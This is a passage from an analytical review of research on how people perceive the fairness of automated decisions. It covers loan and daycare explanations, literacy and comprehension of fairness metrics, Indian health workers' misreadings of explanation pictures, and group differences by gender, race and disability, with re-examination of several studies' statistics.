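| Esch and colleagues | Very strong evidence of higher ratings | Evidence against an average effect |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Not varied | +1.05 standard deviations on informational fairness |
| Henning and Langenbach | Not varied | +0.7 to +1.2 points out of 7 for individual reasons |

Explanations can matter as well as outcomes, despite the results in the first three rows. The transparency that failed consisted of general information about the system, while the explanations that succeeded concerned one person's case. But the participants who received those explanations were onlookers, and someone who has lost money or a place for her child may be harder to persuade with the same reasons.

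In a 2022 study, Shulner-Tal and colleagues varied both the outcome and the explanation. According to the summary in *Who Made That Decision and Why?*, explanations had a negligible effect on perceived fairness when the outcome was negative and a significant effect when it was positive. If that is right, explanations are least effective for people who receive negative outcomes, who need them most. But explanations raised ratings for both Kim's rejection and the mother's failed daycare application, which were also negative outcomes. Nobody has yet settled this with an experiment in which people receive real refusals, some with individual reasons and some without.

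Yurrita and colleagues found that an explanation raised informational fairness by about the same amount whether the stakes of the decision were higher or lower. They told half of their participants that Kim wanted a loan to buy a house and the other half that it was for a holiday, and participants agreed that more was at stake with the house. However, they were judging a decision about someone else. A participant's own stake may matter more than the size of another person's, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

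The content of the explanation probably matters most. Henning and Langenbach's counterfactuals gave an ordinary administrative reason and raised fairness ratings by up to 1.10 points. Dodge and colleagues also used counterfactuals, but when these exposed discrimination by showing that a defendant's race had decided the prediction, people who objected to the use of race gave lower ratings.

Even two acceptable reasons can affect perceived fairness differently. In the daycare scenario, participants rated the decision as fairer when the letter gave a lack of places as the cause than when it gave the counterfactual that the mother could have considered centres further away. Perhaps the counterfactual implied that she was to blame. In the asylum scenario, participants rated the decision as slightly fairer with the counterfactual than with the cause, but the difference was not significant.

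The average effect of explanations depends on which decisions researchers choose to explain. Yurrita and colleagues left gender and marital status out of the bank's criteria because the law protects them, which gave participants little to object to. Schoeffer and colleagues described a model that used gender, an obvious ground for objection. A bank with a discriminatory model should expect honest explanations to lower its fairness ratings, which gives it a motive to offer explanations that hide the bias.

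## Digital literacy, AI literacy and understanding of explanations

An honest explanation can expose a discriminatory model only to people who can follow the explanation. Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant a link to a web page that reads, "Our model is 95% confident that you would not repay. Your debts counted most." She needs digital literacy to open the page and judge whether it comes from her bank. She needs general literacy to read it and numeracy to make sense of the 95%. She needs some AI literacy to know that a prediction made with 95% confidence can still be wrong in her case.

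People can have one of these abilities without the others. A retired bookkeeper may understand percentages but be unable to log in, while her grandson may log in easily but not know what a figure such as 95% refers to. Researchers can ask people to rate their own ability or set them a task, as in these invented examples.

| Ability | Self-rating | Test |
|---|---|---|
| General literacy | "How well do you read?" | Read a refusal letter and name the reason |
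| Numeracy | "How good are you with percentages?" | Work out 45% of 200 customers |
| Digital literacy | "How confident are you online?" | Find the appeal form on the bank's website |
| AI literacy | "How much do you know about AI?" | Say whether a model can be wrong about a person when all its data are correct |

Tests take longer than self-ratings or stand-ins such as schooling or smartphone ownership, and they can embarrass people who do badly, but both alternatives can mislead. In *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 community health workers in rural India. Seventeen used a smartphone, but six of the 21 said they often needed someone else's help to operate their phone.

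### What non-experts understand of fairness metrics

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested understanding directly in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*. They turned each metric into a rule that a hiring manager must follow and asked nine questions about it. For example, demographic parity required the share of women among people who got job offers to equal their share among applicants. One question was whether this rule always lets the manager send offers only to the most qualified applicants. It does not, because the most qualified applicants might all be men.

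In an August 2019 survey about one fairness rule, demographic parity, 147 people in the United States answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. In a second survey in early 2020, 349 people each saw one of four fairness rules: demographic parity, equalised odds or one of two versions of equal opportunity. Their average score was 53%. Most of the questions were true/false or yes/no, and guessing gets about half of those right, so many participants probably understood very little.

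Scores rose with education. Participants with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school (95% confidence interval 4 to 23 points). The size of this gap is uncertain because only about 24 participants had not finished high school. Participants with only a high school education did no better than those who had not finished. Saha and colleagues also excluded people whose written answers made no sense or were not in English, which may have removed some of those who understood least.

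The wording of a rule may also affect how well people understand it. Participants scored lowest on a version of equal opportunity that requires equal shares of qualified women and qualified men to go without an offer. This is the same requirement as equal opportunity in the bank example, but stated in terms of refusals. Several participants couldn't see why a manager would turn down qualified people. A positive wording might have been easier, but Saha and colleagues did not test one. The comparison between rules is also rough because they dropped questions that fitted poorly with the others, which left four questions for this rule and seven or eight for each of the rest.

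Self-ratings were a poor guide to these scores. In the first survey, people who were more confident that they could apply the rule scored higher (a correlation of 0.39). In the second, larger survey, confidence was unrelated to the score, and the typical participant agreed that they were confident. Asking people to explain the rule in their own words worked much better. Those who explained it correctly scored 83% on average, compared with 52% for those who explained it incorrectly. An interviewer can also ask for this explanation aloud if a person does not read.

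Participants who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity got 7.0 questions right on average, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. Saha and colleagues worry that people who understand fairness metrics least are also the least likely to protest. But the relationship was very weak in the second survey (a correlation of 0.11 between understanding and disliking the rule), so understanding accounted for only about 1% of the variation in opinion. The cause is also unclear, since careful readers may both score higher and find more to criticise. People may also object to demographic parity because they think managers should hire the best candidate, rather than because they have spotted an injustice.

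### Loan explanations and self-rated AI literacy

The loan experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues is one of the few that measured both AI literacy and one aspect of perceived fairness. Its 397 participants read about refused applicants, such as an unmarried man who earned $3,069 a month and wanted to borrow $71,000 over 480 months. A quarter learned only that the company had refused. Another quarter also saw the eleven factors the system used, with the applicant's values. A third group also saw a ranking of the factors, and the last group also saw three changes, any one of which would have led to approval. For this man, the changes were adding a co-applicant who earned at least $800 a month, shortening the term to 408 months or less, and choosing a property in a rural area.

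| What participants saw | Informational fairness (1–5) | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Factors and ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Factors, ranking and changes | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

Informational fairness rose with each addition, although the first rise was not significant. The first addition both showed people the factors and told them that the decision was automated. Trust rose more slowly, and no single addition raised it significantly. The last column probably overstates how good the explanations were. Schoeffer and colleagues counted people who left the question blank as having enough information, and people who find writing hard are more likely to leave it blank.

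Even the fullest explanation required some AI literacy. One participant found it odd that the length of the loan ranked ninth of eleven factors, yet shortening it would have reversed the decision. Both can be true because the ranking describes the model's behaviour across all applicants, while the change concerns only one applicant, but the explanation did not include this distinction. Other participants could not tell from the ranking whether being married helped or hurt an applicant.

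Participants who rated their AI literacy higher also gave higher ratings for informational fairness. The standardised coefficient was 0.31, compared with 0.47 for the amount of explanation. These participants also trusted the system more, but only to the extent that they found the information better. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people with lower computer literacy also gave lower fairness ratings in the earlier experiment on the "Masters" qualification.

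It is unclear how much of this is due to knowledge, because the AI-literacy score did not test what participants knew. It came from four questions: how participants would describe their knowledge of AI, whether their job involved working with it, whether they felt confident interacting with it and whether they understood what the term meant. A computer science student without a job would get a low score on the question about work, and 46% of the participants were students. The shared factor behind the four questions also explained, on average, only 41% of the variation in the answers, below the 50% researchers usually want.

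Like the AI literacy scale, the informational fairness scale includes a self-rating, "I understand the process by which the decision was made". Generally confident people would tend to score high on both scales, whether or not they had understood anything, which would raise the correlation between the two scores. Even so, the correlation was only 0.25, so AI literacy on its own accounted for about 6% of the variation in informational fairness.

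The analysis also does not show whether explanations are less helpful to people with low AI literacy. Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether AI-literate people gave higher ratings overall, but not whether the effect of the amount of explanation depended on AI literacy.

### Human and automated decisions

A companion study, *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2022), came closer to testing an interaction. The researchers told half of the participants that an automated system had refused the loan and the other half that a person had. Everyone saw the fullest explanation from the loan experiment. The researchers kept 196 responses after dropping four people who failed an attention check.

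In one study, participants rated informational fairness higher for an automated system than for a human (3.68 against 3.47, p = 0.017), although the researchers had expected them to prefer the human. Trust did not differ significantly. When the researchers split the sample at the median of self-rated AI literacy, the more literate half rated the automated system significantly higher for both informational fairness (p = 0.021) and trust (p = 0.042). The less literate half showed no significant difference for either (p = 0.312 and p = 0.995).

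Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that AI literacy changes how people respond to the two kinds of decision-maker. A significant result in only one half of the sample does not show that the halves differ, however. The researchers report no direct test, but the p-values allow a rough one. For informational fairness, they correspond to z-values of about 2.3 and 1.0. If the halves are equally large and their ratings equally spread out, the z for the difference is

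(2.3 − 1.0) ÷ √2 ≈ 0.9

which is far from significant. For trust it is about 1.4, which is not significant either. The less literate half may therefore have preferred the automated system's explanations too, only with a less clear result.

The split also loses information, because it treats a person just below the median like the least literate person in the sample. The label "high AI literacy" is generous, since the average self-rating was 2.87 out of 5 and some people in the upper half probably rated themselves near the middle of the scale.

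It would be unwise to count the two experiments as independent confirmations of each other, because some of the same responses may be in both datasets. The automated system's average of 3.68 is identical to that of the fullest explanation in the loan experiment, and the AI-literacy scores have the same average, spread and reliability in both experiments.

In their written comments, several participants said that an automated system must be fair because it was "purely looking at numbers". They were young, 26 years old on average, and comfortable enough online to use Prolific. If people with that belief also tend to rate their AI knowledge highly, then self-rated AI literacy partly measures enthusiasm for the technology.

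### Health workers in rural India

Okolo and colleagues studied community health workers in India, who have far less exposure to AI. These village women go door to door giving advice and basic care after a few weeks of medical training. They are closer to the loan officer in the bank example than to the applicant, because an app would advise them about other people's babies.

The 2021 study took place by telephone during the pandemic. Each of the 21 women first watched a short video in Hindi in which a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone and an app diagnoses pneumonia. The script mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes, but the video contained no explanation of the diagnosis. None of the women could say what artificial intelligence was. Seventeen said they would trust the app, and six said they would believe it over their own diagnosis if the two conflicted.

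Most, however, thought the app could make mistakes. Fifteen expected to notice when it was wrong, and only one thought she might miss an error. Twelve would repeat a check if they doubted the result, as they had done with faulty thermometers during COVID-19 screening. Repeating a scan helps if the photo was blurred, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time, for example with babies who have darker skin. Some would repeat the scan until the result matched their own judgement, so the app would add nothing to it.

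The families might never hear of such a conflict. Three of the women said they would keep a malfunction or a disagreement with the app to themselves because they feared losing their patients' trust. Okolo and colleagues found that 19 of the 21 women expected patients to trust the health worker more than the app.

In a second study, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) visited 35 health workers and showed them explanations. On average, the women were 43 years old and had worked in the job for 14 years. Thirteen had finished only middle school, 15 had finished high school and seven had a degree. None used a computer. Each woman photographed a yellow-tinted baby doll with a tablet, and a mock-up of an app then "diagnosed" jaundice, a condition that turns the skin yellow. The researchers had chosen the results beforehand instead of running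 a model.

Two kinds of picture explained the diagnosis. One imitated LIME and coloured the body parts that supported the prediction yellow and the rest grey. The other imitated SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to the prediction, and placed yellow and green squares on three pictures of the baby, one each for mild, moderate and severe jaundice. The researchers had removed the red that both methods normally use because staff at a local organisation warned that health workers would see red as a sign of danger.

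All 35 women struggled to interpret the coloured areas in the app's pictures. They mostly thought these areas showed where the baby had jaundice, not which parts of the baby had led the app to its prediction. This is a reasonable way to read a medical picture, but it didn't fit all the details. Yellow squares on the hands and feet indicated severe jaundice, while squares on the shoulders, arms, torso and legs indicated moderate jaundice. The picture for moderate jaundice could therefore have more yellow squares than the one for severe jaundice, and some women concluded that somebody had mixed up the labels.

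Other misreadings came from the women's experience:

- Several took the row of pictures for a story in which one baby fell ill, recovered and relapsed, or for several different babies.
- One woman thought that the grey on the baby's face in the LIME picture meant darker skin.
- One read "95% confidence" as a body temperature of 95 degrees Fahrenheit, then got stuck because the other two pictures had values of 3 and 2.
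- Many read −0.000010 on the number line as 10.
- When the researchers made the less likely pictures smaller, women took the sizes for the ages of different children.

Only one of the 35 used the colour scale effectively. A few women said they understood the pictures, but described something quite different from the intended meaning and changed their account whenever the interviewer asked again. A questionnaire item such as "I understood the explanation" would have wrongly counted them as having understood.

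Some participants thought the system was infallible because they compared it with thermometers and blood pressure monitors, which give a reading without a reason and are usually right. One said, "A machine can never be wrong". When a picture contradicted what they knew about jaundice, women doubted their own knowledge rather than the app. Having an explanation on the screen increased most women's already high trust, even though they could not follow it.

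Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) review both studies and conclude that health workers increasingly have to use AI tools whose failures they are not equipped to recognise. Both studies predate many current chatbots, and more of these workers may have heard of AI since. But the misreadings of percentages, colours and picture sequences did not depend on whether the women had heard of AI, so familiarity with chatbots may do little to prevent these errors.

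### From literacy to perceived fairness

Literacy could affect perceived fairness in at least three ways. People may be unable to follow an explanation, may defer to the machine whatever the explanation contains, or may understand enough to notice faults. These lead to different fairness ratings when a system really is unfair.

| Path | Fair system, honest explanation | Unfair system, honest explanation |
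|---|---|---|
| Cannot follow the explanation | Little change in ratings | Little change in ratings |
| Defers to the machine | High ratings | High ratings |
| Notices faults | High ratings | Low ratings |

The 2024 interviews in India and the test scores that Saha and colleagues collected are good evidence that many people cannot follow explanations. The evidence that this difficulty changes fairness ratings is much weaker, and is mainly the correlation between self-rated AI literacy and informational fairness in the loan experiment.

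Deference is well documented among the health workers, but neither study asked them about fairness. A woman who believes that an app diagnoses jaundice correctly may not accept an automated refusal of her own loan. The comparison of human and automated decisions does not support the idea that deference is most common among people with low AI literacy. The half of participants with lower AI literacy did not favour the automated system more strongly than the other half, and if anything favoured it less. However, those participants were Prolific users and had little in common with women who had never heard of AI.

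As for noticing faults, people who understood a metric better tended to dislike it more, but the link was very small. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, in which some people's fairness ratings fell once they understood an algorithm, because its definition of fairness differed from their own. Experiments with deliberately biased models have also found that better understanding lowers trust. Neither loan study included a deliberately biased model, so neither could have shown that AI-literate people are better at detecting one.

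These paths can also cancel out when ratings are averaged. Suppose half of a low-literacy group defers to an unfair system and rates it 5 out of 5, while the other half cannot follow the explanation and rates it 2, for an average of 3.5. A more literate group might also average 3.5 because everyone noticed the fault and considered it moderately serious. Researchers who compared only the averages would report that literacy made no difference.

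To separate the paths, researchers would need to test what participants understood and to show some a fair system and others an unfair one. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which they would hope to see fuller explanations of an untrustworthy system raise informational fairness and lower trust.

### Simpler, spoken and conversational explanations

Okolo and colleagues argue that existing explanation methods suit the developers of AI systems and not people like the health workers. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, found no systematic research on how patients in sub-Saharan Africa understand diagnostic AI. Some patients may not know that AI is involved, for instance when they describe their symptoms to a chatbot by phone. An explanation is of little use to people who do not know that an automated decision was made.

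The interviews in India support the claim that these pictures did not work for these users, but not the broader claim that explainable AI does not work for the people who need it most. The study had no comparison group, and the seven women with degrees struggled like the other participants. Engineers who had never seen a SHAP picture might have struggled too. The difficulty may come more from the pictures, which designers can change, than from the women's schooling.

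The researchers tried several changes during the fieldwork. Replacing yellow and grey with two shades of pink did not help much, because women thought the darker pink meant more severe jaundice. Versions without colour did better. In one, body parts were circled and labelled as having contributed more to the prediction. A few women came close to the intended meaning, including one who explained that the stomach, feet, chest and shoulders were helping the computer to identify moderate jaundice. Most still thought the circled parts were symptoms, and women rarely read the label until an interviewer asked them to.

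This is encouraging but weak evidence for adapted formats, because different women saw different versions without random assignment, and the interviewers helped some of them. Okolo and colleagues chose pictures because earlier research found that graphical interfaces suit people with low literacy. Pictures remove the need to read sentences, but people still have to understand their conventions, such as what a colour or a row of images means.

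A spoken explanation would likewise remove only one barrier. The woman who took "95% confidence" for a temperature would probably have made the same mistake if the app had read it aloud. In a conversation, she could ask what the 95 refers to. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that interactive ones contributed most to users' understanding but were the least common. Chatbots have since made such conversations much cheaper to offer.

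An engaging format can also increase deference. Sehgal and colleagues describe an experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues in which Indian health workers received information from a chatbot either as a story or as plain facts. The workers preferred the stories, but relied on them uncritically when a case was ambiguous. In their own study, Sehgal and colleagues had 20 health workers practise difficult conversations with a chatbot. Several suggested playing its voice to patients' relatives, although it was only a training tool. A friendly spoken explanation from a bank could similarly lead applicants to rate a decision as fairer without understanding it any better.

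Making an explanation easier to check seems more promising than making it more appealing. Okolo and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people relied less blindly on AI when verifying an explanation took less effort. For example, the lender could send the refused applicant a letter listing her recorded monthly debt payments and a number to call if the figure is wrong. She could compare the figure with her bank statement without knowing anything about models.

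Teaching is another possibility. Schoeffer and colleagues mention a study by Pierson in which students attended a lecture and a discussion on algorithmic fairness. Afterwards, they cared more about transparency and were more open to using algorithms instead of judges. But few people will attend a lecture before they apply for a loan, and students are not the people who struggle most to understand explanations.

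Different groups may need explanations in different forms. An older man with poor eyesight may need larger print or a phone call, while a migrant may read well but in a different language. Translating an explanation can change its meaning. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophesied", and one health worker inferred from it that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. She was more cautious than the women who thought a machine could not be wrong.

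These studies offer little guidance on older people, migrants or people who cannot read. Fewer than 1% of the participants in the loan experiment were retired, Saha and colleagues required fluent English, and every health worker in the 2024 study had at least finished middle school. A bank that serves these groups would have to test its own explanations. It could start by reading its refusal letter aloud to a few refused applicants and asking each to say, in their own words, why the bank refused and what they could do about it.

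## Differences by gender, race and disability

Two people who understand an explanation equally well may still disagree about whether the decision is fair. If a bank's model approves fewer women than men, a woman may rate it less fair than a man does because she has experienced discrimination and recognises it, because she stands to lose money, or because she believes, unlike him, that women are a disadvantaged group.

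These accounts lead to different predictions about a model biased against men. If people judge by self-interest, men should object to it as strongly as women object to one biased against women. If experience of discrimination matters most, men should object less, because fewer of them have faced it. If beliefs about who is disadvantaged matter most, women and men who share those beliefs should give similar ratings, whichever gender the model is biased against.

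### Women and men in an investment game

Gaba and colleagues designed an investment game that tests self-interest fairly directly. They analysed the answers of 1,326 Americans, who each made 48 choices between a fair model and a biased one with a higher average return. The biased model favoured women half of the time and men the other half. Some participants invested for themselves and others for a client of unknown gender.

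Overall, women chose the fair model 48.7% of the time and men 35.9%.

| Investing for | Biased model favours | Women who chose the fair model | Men who chose the fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Their own gender | 26.1% | 17.3% |
| Themselves | The other gender | 68.5% | 49.6% |
| A client | Their own gender | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| A client | The other gender | 58.4% | 41.7% |

Self-interest had a large effect. Among people who invested for themselves, women chose fairly 42 percentage points more often, and men 32 points more often, when the biased model worked against their own gender. The average difference between women and men was only 14 points.

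But women chose the fair model more often than men in every row, including those where the bias favoured women, so self-interest does not explain the difference. In some rounds, the biased model paid one gender the same as the fair model did and the other gender more. When their own gender missed out on the extra money, 69.3% of men still chose the biased model, compared with 41.4% of women. Gaba and colleagues suspect that some men accepted bias against men because they did not want to seem prejudiced against women.

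The written reasons suggest that women more often compared the returns for the two genders, while men tended to focus on the highest return. However, the returns were imaginary, and everyone received the same pay whatever they chose. People may give up imaginary returns more easily than real ones.

Another 119 participants were non-binary or preferred to describe their gender themselves. In one set of conditions, they chose the fair model 64.6% of the time, more often than women (56.0%) or men (41.5%). This figure is hard to interpret because the game showed returns only for women and men. Some non-binary participants wrote that they were indifferent, since neither number applied to them, and others based their choice on the sex assigned to them at birth. Gaba and colleagues call the omission an unintended flaw in their design.

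### The precision of the gender gap

Gaba and colleagues report a standard error of 0.125 percentage points for the women's and men's shares, which is far too small. The 599 women and 608 men made about 58,000 choices in total, and the regression the researchers describe treats these choices as independent because it has no term for the individual participant.

Even if they were independent, the standard error of the 12.8-point gap would be larger than that:

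√(0.487 × 0.513 ÷ 28,752 + 0.359 × 0.641 ÷ 29,184) ≈ 0.0041, or 0.41 percentage points

A design effect corrects for repeated choices by the same person. The result depends on ρ, the correlation between those choices, which is unknown here, so the table shows several values.

| ρ | Design effect | Standard error of the gap (points) | 95% confidence interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 12.0 to 13.6 |
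| 0.2 | 10.4 | 1.31 | 10.2 to 15.4 |
| 0.4 | 19.8 | 1.81 | 9.2 to 16.4 |
| 1 | 48 | 2.82 | 7.3 to 18.3 |

The last row is the worst case, in which each participant's 48 choices contain no more information than a single choice. Even then, the gap would be 4.5 standard errors from zero. Women and men almost certainly differed in this game, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the published standard error suggests. A second experiment with 410 new participants found a similar gap, with 47.1% fair choices among women and 36.5% among men.

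Gaba and colleagues also report a smaller finding, that investing for a client instead of oneself affected women and men differently. The gender gap was 13.9 points among people who invested for themselves and 11.6 points among those who invested for a client. After the correction, if ρ is 0.2, this difference of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 2.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Text, bar charts and warnings

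Participants in the first experiment saw each model's past returns as either text or a bar chart. They chose the fair model 49.8% of the time with text and 34.8% with charts. This may be because the difference between women's and men's returns is easy to work out from written numbers, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

The second experiment tested eight wordings and four chart styles. The order reversed, with participants choosing the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Half of the 410 participants saw text and half saw charts. If ρ is 0.2, the standard error of this difference is therefore at least 2 points, so the reversal is probably due to chance.

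The result looked highly significant in the published analysis because of how the researchers used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. They drew 100 samples and ran their test on them as if they were new observations. The test had 9,504 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations it assumed, although only 410 people took part. Drawing 1,000 samples would have made the test statistic about ten times larger without adding any participants.

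It is more surprising that the 15-point advantage of text disappeared, because chance is unlikely to explain such a large change. Gaba and colleagues point out that the second experiment used only two levels of bias, while the first used many. If that explains the change, text helps people avoid a biased model only at some levels of bias.

A plain warning had a clearer effect. In a third experiment with 209 people, some charts carried the sentence "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". Participants chose the fair model 38.0% of the time without a warning, 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model, and 25.4% when it was on the fair model. Many people therefore believed the warning over the numbers they were shown.

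### Women, men and counterfactual explanations

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, did vary the explanation. They asked 236 Mechanical Turk workers, 89 women and 147 men, to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. Participants saw no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with exact values or a counterfactual with ranges. In the last group, for example, they might read that a house with 10 to 15 square metres less living space would be worth €50,000 less. Only the group that saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations, and it also relied on the AI more often.

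Women's estimates were closer to the true prices than men's, and women more often let the AI decide. Röber and colleagues interpret the smaller errors as better understanding of the model. But in the first task, participants saw the AI's prediction before giving their own, so someone could do well by copying it without understanding the model. Copying may not fully explain the gender difference, because the researchers describe it as consistent across their analyses, and in one task participants had to guess both the price and the AI's prediction without seeing the prediction first.

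The researchers suggest that counterfactual explanations may work better for women than for men. Their result does not show this, because women did better on average across all four conditions, one of which had no explanation. The researchers report no test of the interaction between gender and condition, and with only about 22 women per condition, such a test would have had little power. Participants also did not rate fairness, so even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about perceived fairness.

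### Bias against oneself and bias against a friend

On race, Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, compared bias against oneself with bias against someone else. They asked 604 Americans (442 White people and 162 people of colour) to think of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which an automated system treated the two of them differently, such as a banking website charging one of them higher interest. Half of the participants always did worse than their friend, and the other half always did better.

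After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the outcome was "for you". The table shows the averages.

| | Friend does worse | Participant does worse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | 3.09 | 3.14 | +0.05 |
| Participants of colour | 3.31 | 2.83 | −0.49 |

The drop among people of colour was significant (p = 0.005), and so was the difference between the two groups' changes (p = 0.008). Bias against oneself therefore mattered more to people of colour. Among White participants, perceived fairness rose by 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.645), so the result does not support the claim in Kim and colleagues' abstract that this group showed the opposite pattern for fairness. Trust did move in opposite directions when participants did worse than their friend, falling by 0.40 among people of colour and rising by 0.28 among White participants.

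The difference may arise partly because participants were never told that race caused the unequal treatment. A Black woman whose bank charges her more than her White friend may suspect discrimination, while a White woman in the same position may blame her credit history or a computer error. If so, the experiment measured both how readily people suspect discrimination and how unfair they consider it.

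The words "for you" are another complication, because someone who gets the lower interest rate can truthfully call the outcome fair for herself while thinking the bank cheated her friend. White participants who were thinking of a friend of colour may also have been reluctant to call that friend's disadvantage fair.

Of the 162 people of colour, 68 imagined a friend from another minority (a Black participant imagining an Asian friend, for example). Their fairness ratings also fell when they did worse than the friend, although the effect seemed weaker than among those who imagined a White friend. People considered higher insurance premiums, lower salaries and higher interest rates the least fair outcomes, so money seems to matter as well as who is treated worse.

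### Algorithms that favour marginalised groups

Lima and colleagues asked about systems that deliberately favour a disadvantaged group, which Kim and colleagues did not. In two experiments with a total of 1,193 people, each participant read about an algorithm that advised on hiring or bail. Some read that it treated everyone equally, some that it favoured historically marginalised groups, and some that it favoured historically privileged ones. A control group read nothing about how it treated different groups.

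Participants gave the highest ratings to the algorithm that treated everyone equally and objected to the one that favoured privileged groups. White and non-White participants did not differ significantly in their ratings of either algorithm.

White and non-White participants disagreed about bail only when judging the algorithm that favoured marginalised people. Non-White participants rated it as fairer, and trusted and supported it more, than White participants did. On average, the whole sample rated it about as low as the algorithm that favoured privileged groups. That average mostly reflects the views of the White majority, so a court that consulted only the average would miss the disagreement.

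Only about 50 non-White participants rated each type of bail algorithm, and grouping them together could hide differences between, say, Black and Asian participants. The scenarios also did not specify which groups the algorithm favoured, so participants who gave different ratings may have imagined different groups benefiting.

### Interviewers who look like the applicant

In the experiment in *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), unlike in those studies, participants went through a simulated decision about themselves. The 215 participants, in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, had a short video interview for an imaginary customer support job in July 2025. A realistic AI character who looked Black or White and male or female interviewed each applicant and then rejected them.

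Applicants whose interviewer appeared to be of another race agreed more that their ethnicity had affected how the AI treated them (2.19 against 1.82 on a five-point scale). Both averages are below the midpoint, so applicants in both groups tended to disagree. Applicants' trust in the interviewer, measured before the rejection, was high and did not depend on whether the two looked alike.

The ratings of whether the rejection was fair had an odder pattern.

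| Interviewer resembled the applicant in | Fairness of the outcome (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Neither race nor gender | 2.90 |
| Gender only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Both | 2.92 |

Lau and colleagues suggest that a partial match makes people examine the interviewer more closely, but the pattern may also be due to chance. They report 15 tests on trust, ethnic bias and the fairness of the outcome, and the two significant results (p = 0.027 and p = 0.030) would not remain significant after a correction for that many tests.

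The analysis also combines Black and White applicants, so a Black applicant with a White interviewer and a White applicant with a Black interviewer both count as a mismatch. If people suspect bias because they have experienced discrimination, the mismatch should matter more to the 102 Black applicants than to the 113 White ones, but Lau and colleagues did not report that comparison. They cite an earlier experiment in which Biswas and colleagues used pre-recorded interviewers and found that the interviewer's race and gender had no overall effect on perceived fairness.

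### Disability and gender identity

There is much less evidence on disabled, transgender and non-binary people, and most of it is not about particular decisions. Haimson and three colleagues surveyed Americans about their general attitudes to AI, asking whether they viewed it positively, expected it to improve their lives or work, and planned to use it (Haimson, 2025, *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*).

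Non-binary participants had the most negative attitudes, and transgender participants were also more negative than cisgender participants, whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth. Among cisgender participants, women were more negative than men. Disabled participants were more negative than non-disabled ones, especially if they were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition.

The University of Michigan press release *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the survey of 742 people as nationally representative. Haimson adds that the researchers oversampled transgender, non-binary and disabled people and members of racial minorities, so the overall average does not represent the country unless they weighted the answers.

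By contrast, Black participants viewed AI more positively than White participants did. Haimson calls this surprising, given the evidence of racial bias in AI systems, and suggests it may reflect hope or pragmatism rather than good experiences with AI.

People may also compare AI with the humans it would replace. Someone who expects a loan officer to discriminate against her has less to lose from an automated decision. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bigman and colleagues in which the threat of racial inequality made people, particularly members of minorities, more likely to prefer algorithms to human decision-makers. They also cite a 2021 paper by Lee and Rich on healthcare AI and cultural mistrust to support the view that social groups experience AI differently. A patient who mistrusts doctors may not consider a human doctor safer than AI.

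These general attitudes may not carry over to particular decisions. A disabled person may dislike AI in general but consider an automated approval fair.

In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 47% of disabled and 35% of non-disabled participants who had been denied healthcare suspected that AI was involved. The survey doesn't show how many were right. Still, a hospital or insurer that explains only its automated decisions may leave some patients wondering whether AI was involved in the others. Neither this survey nor the previous one can replace research with people subject to automated decisions, including benefit claimants and disabled job seekers.

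### Studies that found no difference

Several studies looked for group differences and found none, but these results are easy to overlook. Meyer and colleagues recorded their participants' gender, age, education and AI experience. The participants' ratings covered eight situations, including tax audits and tumour detection. The study found no significant trends for any of these characteristics, but the paper mentions this only in a short passage on limitations, so a search of abstracts for gender differences would miss it.

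The sample included about 210 women and 141 men, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gender difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in average ratings. The study could easily have missed smaller differences. Its measure of AI experience was also crude, because it was a single question about whether people used AI or automated decision systems at work or school.

Lima and colleagues tested whether gender affected how people rated the different types of algorithm. They found no interaction between gender and algorithm type for any of the four ratings in either experiment. In the hiring experiment, they found no interaction with race either. For a company that uses AI in hiring, these null results are at least as relevant as the racial split over bail.

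Gaba and colleagues also examined age, education, income and race. They found some effects but describe them as negligible. When an analysis treats tens of thousands of choices as independent, even tiny differences will be statistically significant, so the small size of the effects is more informative here than their significance.

These results are compatible with the gender gap in the investment game, because choosing the fair model in that game meant giving up some average return, whereas participants in the other two studies could call a model unfair without losing money. Women and men may often agree about what is fair but differ in how much they would give up for it. Nobody has tested this by having the same people both rate the models and invest in them.

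### Experience, self-interest or beliefs

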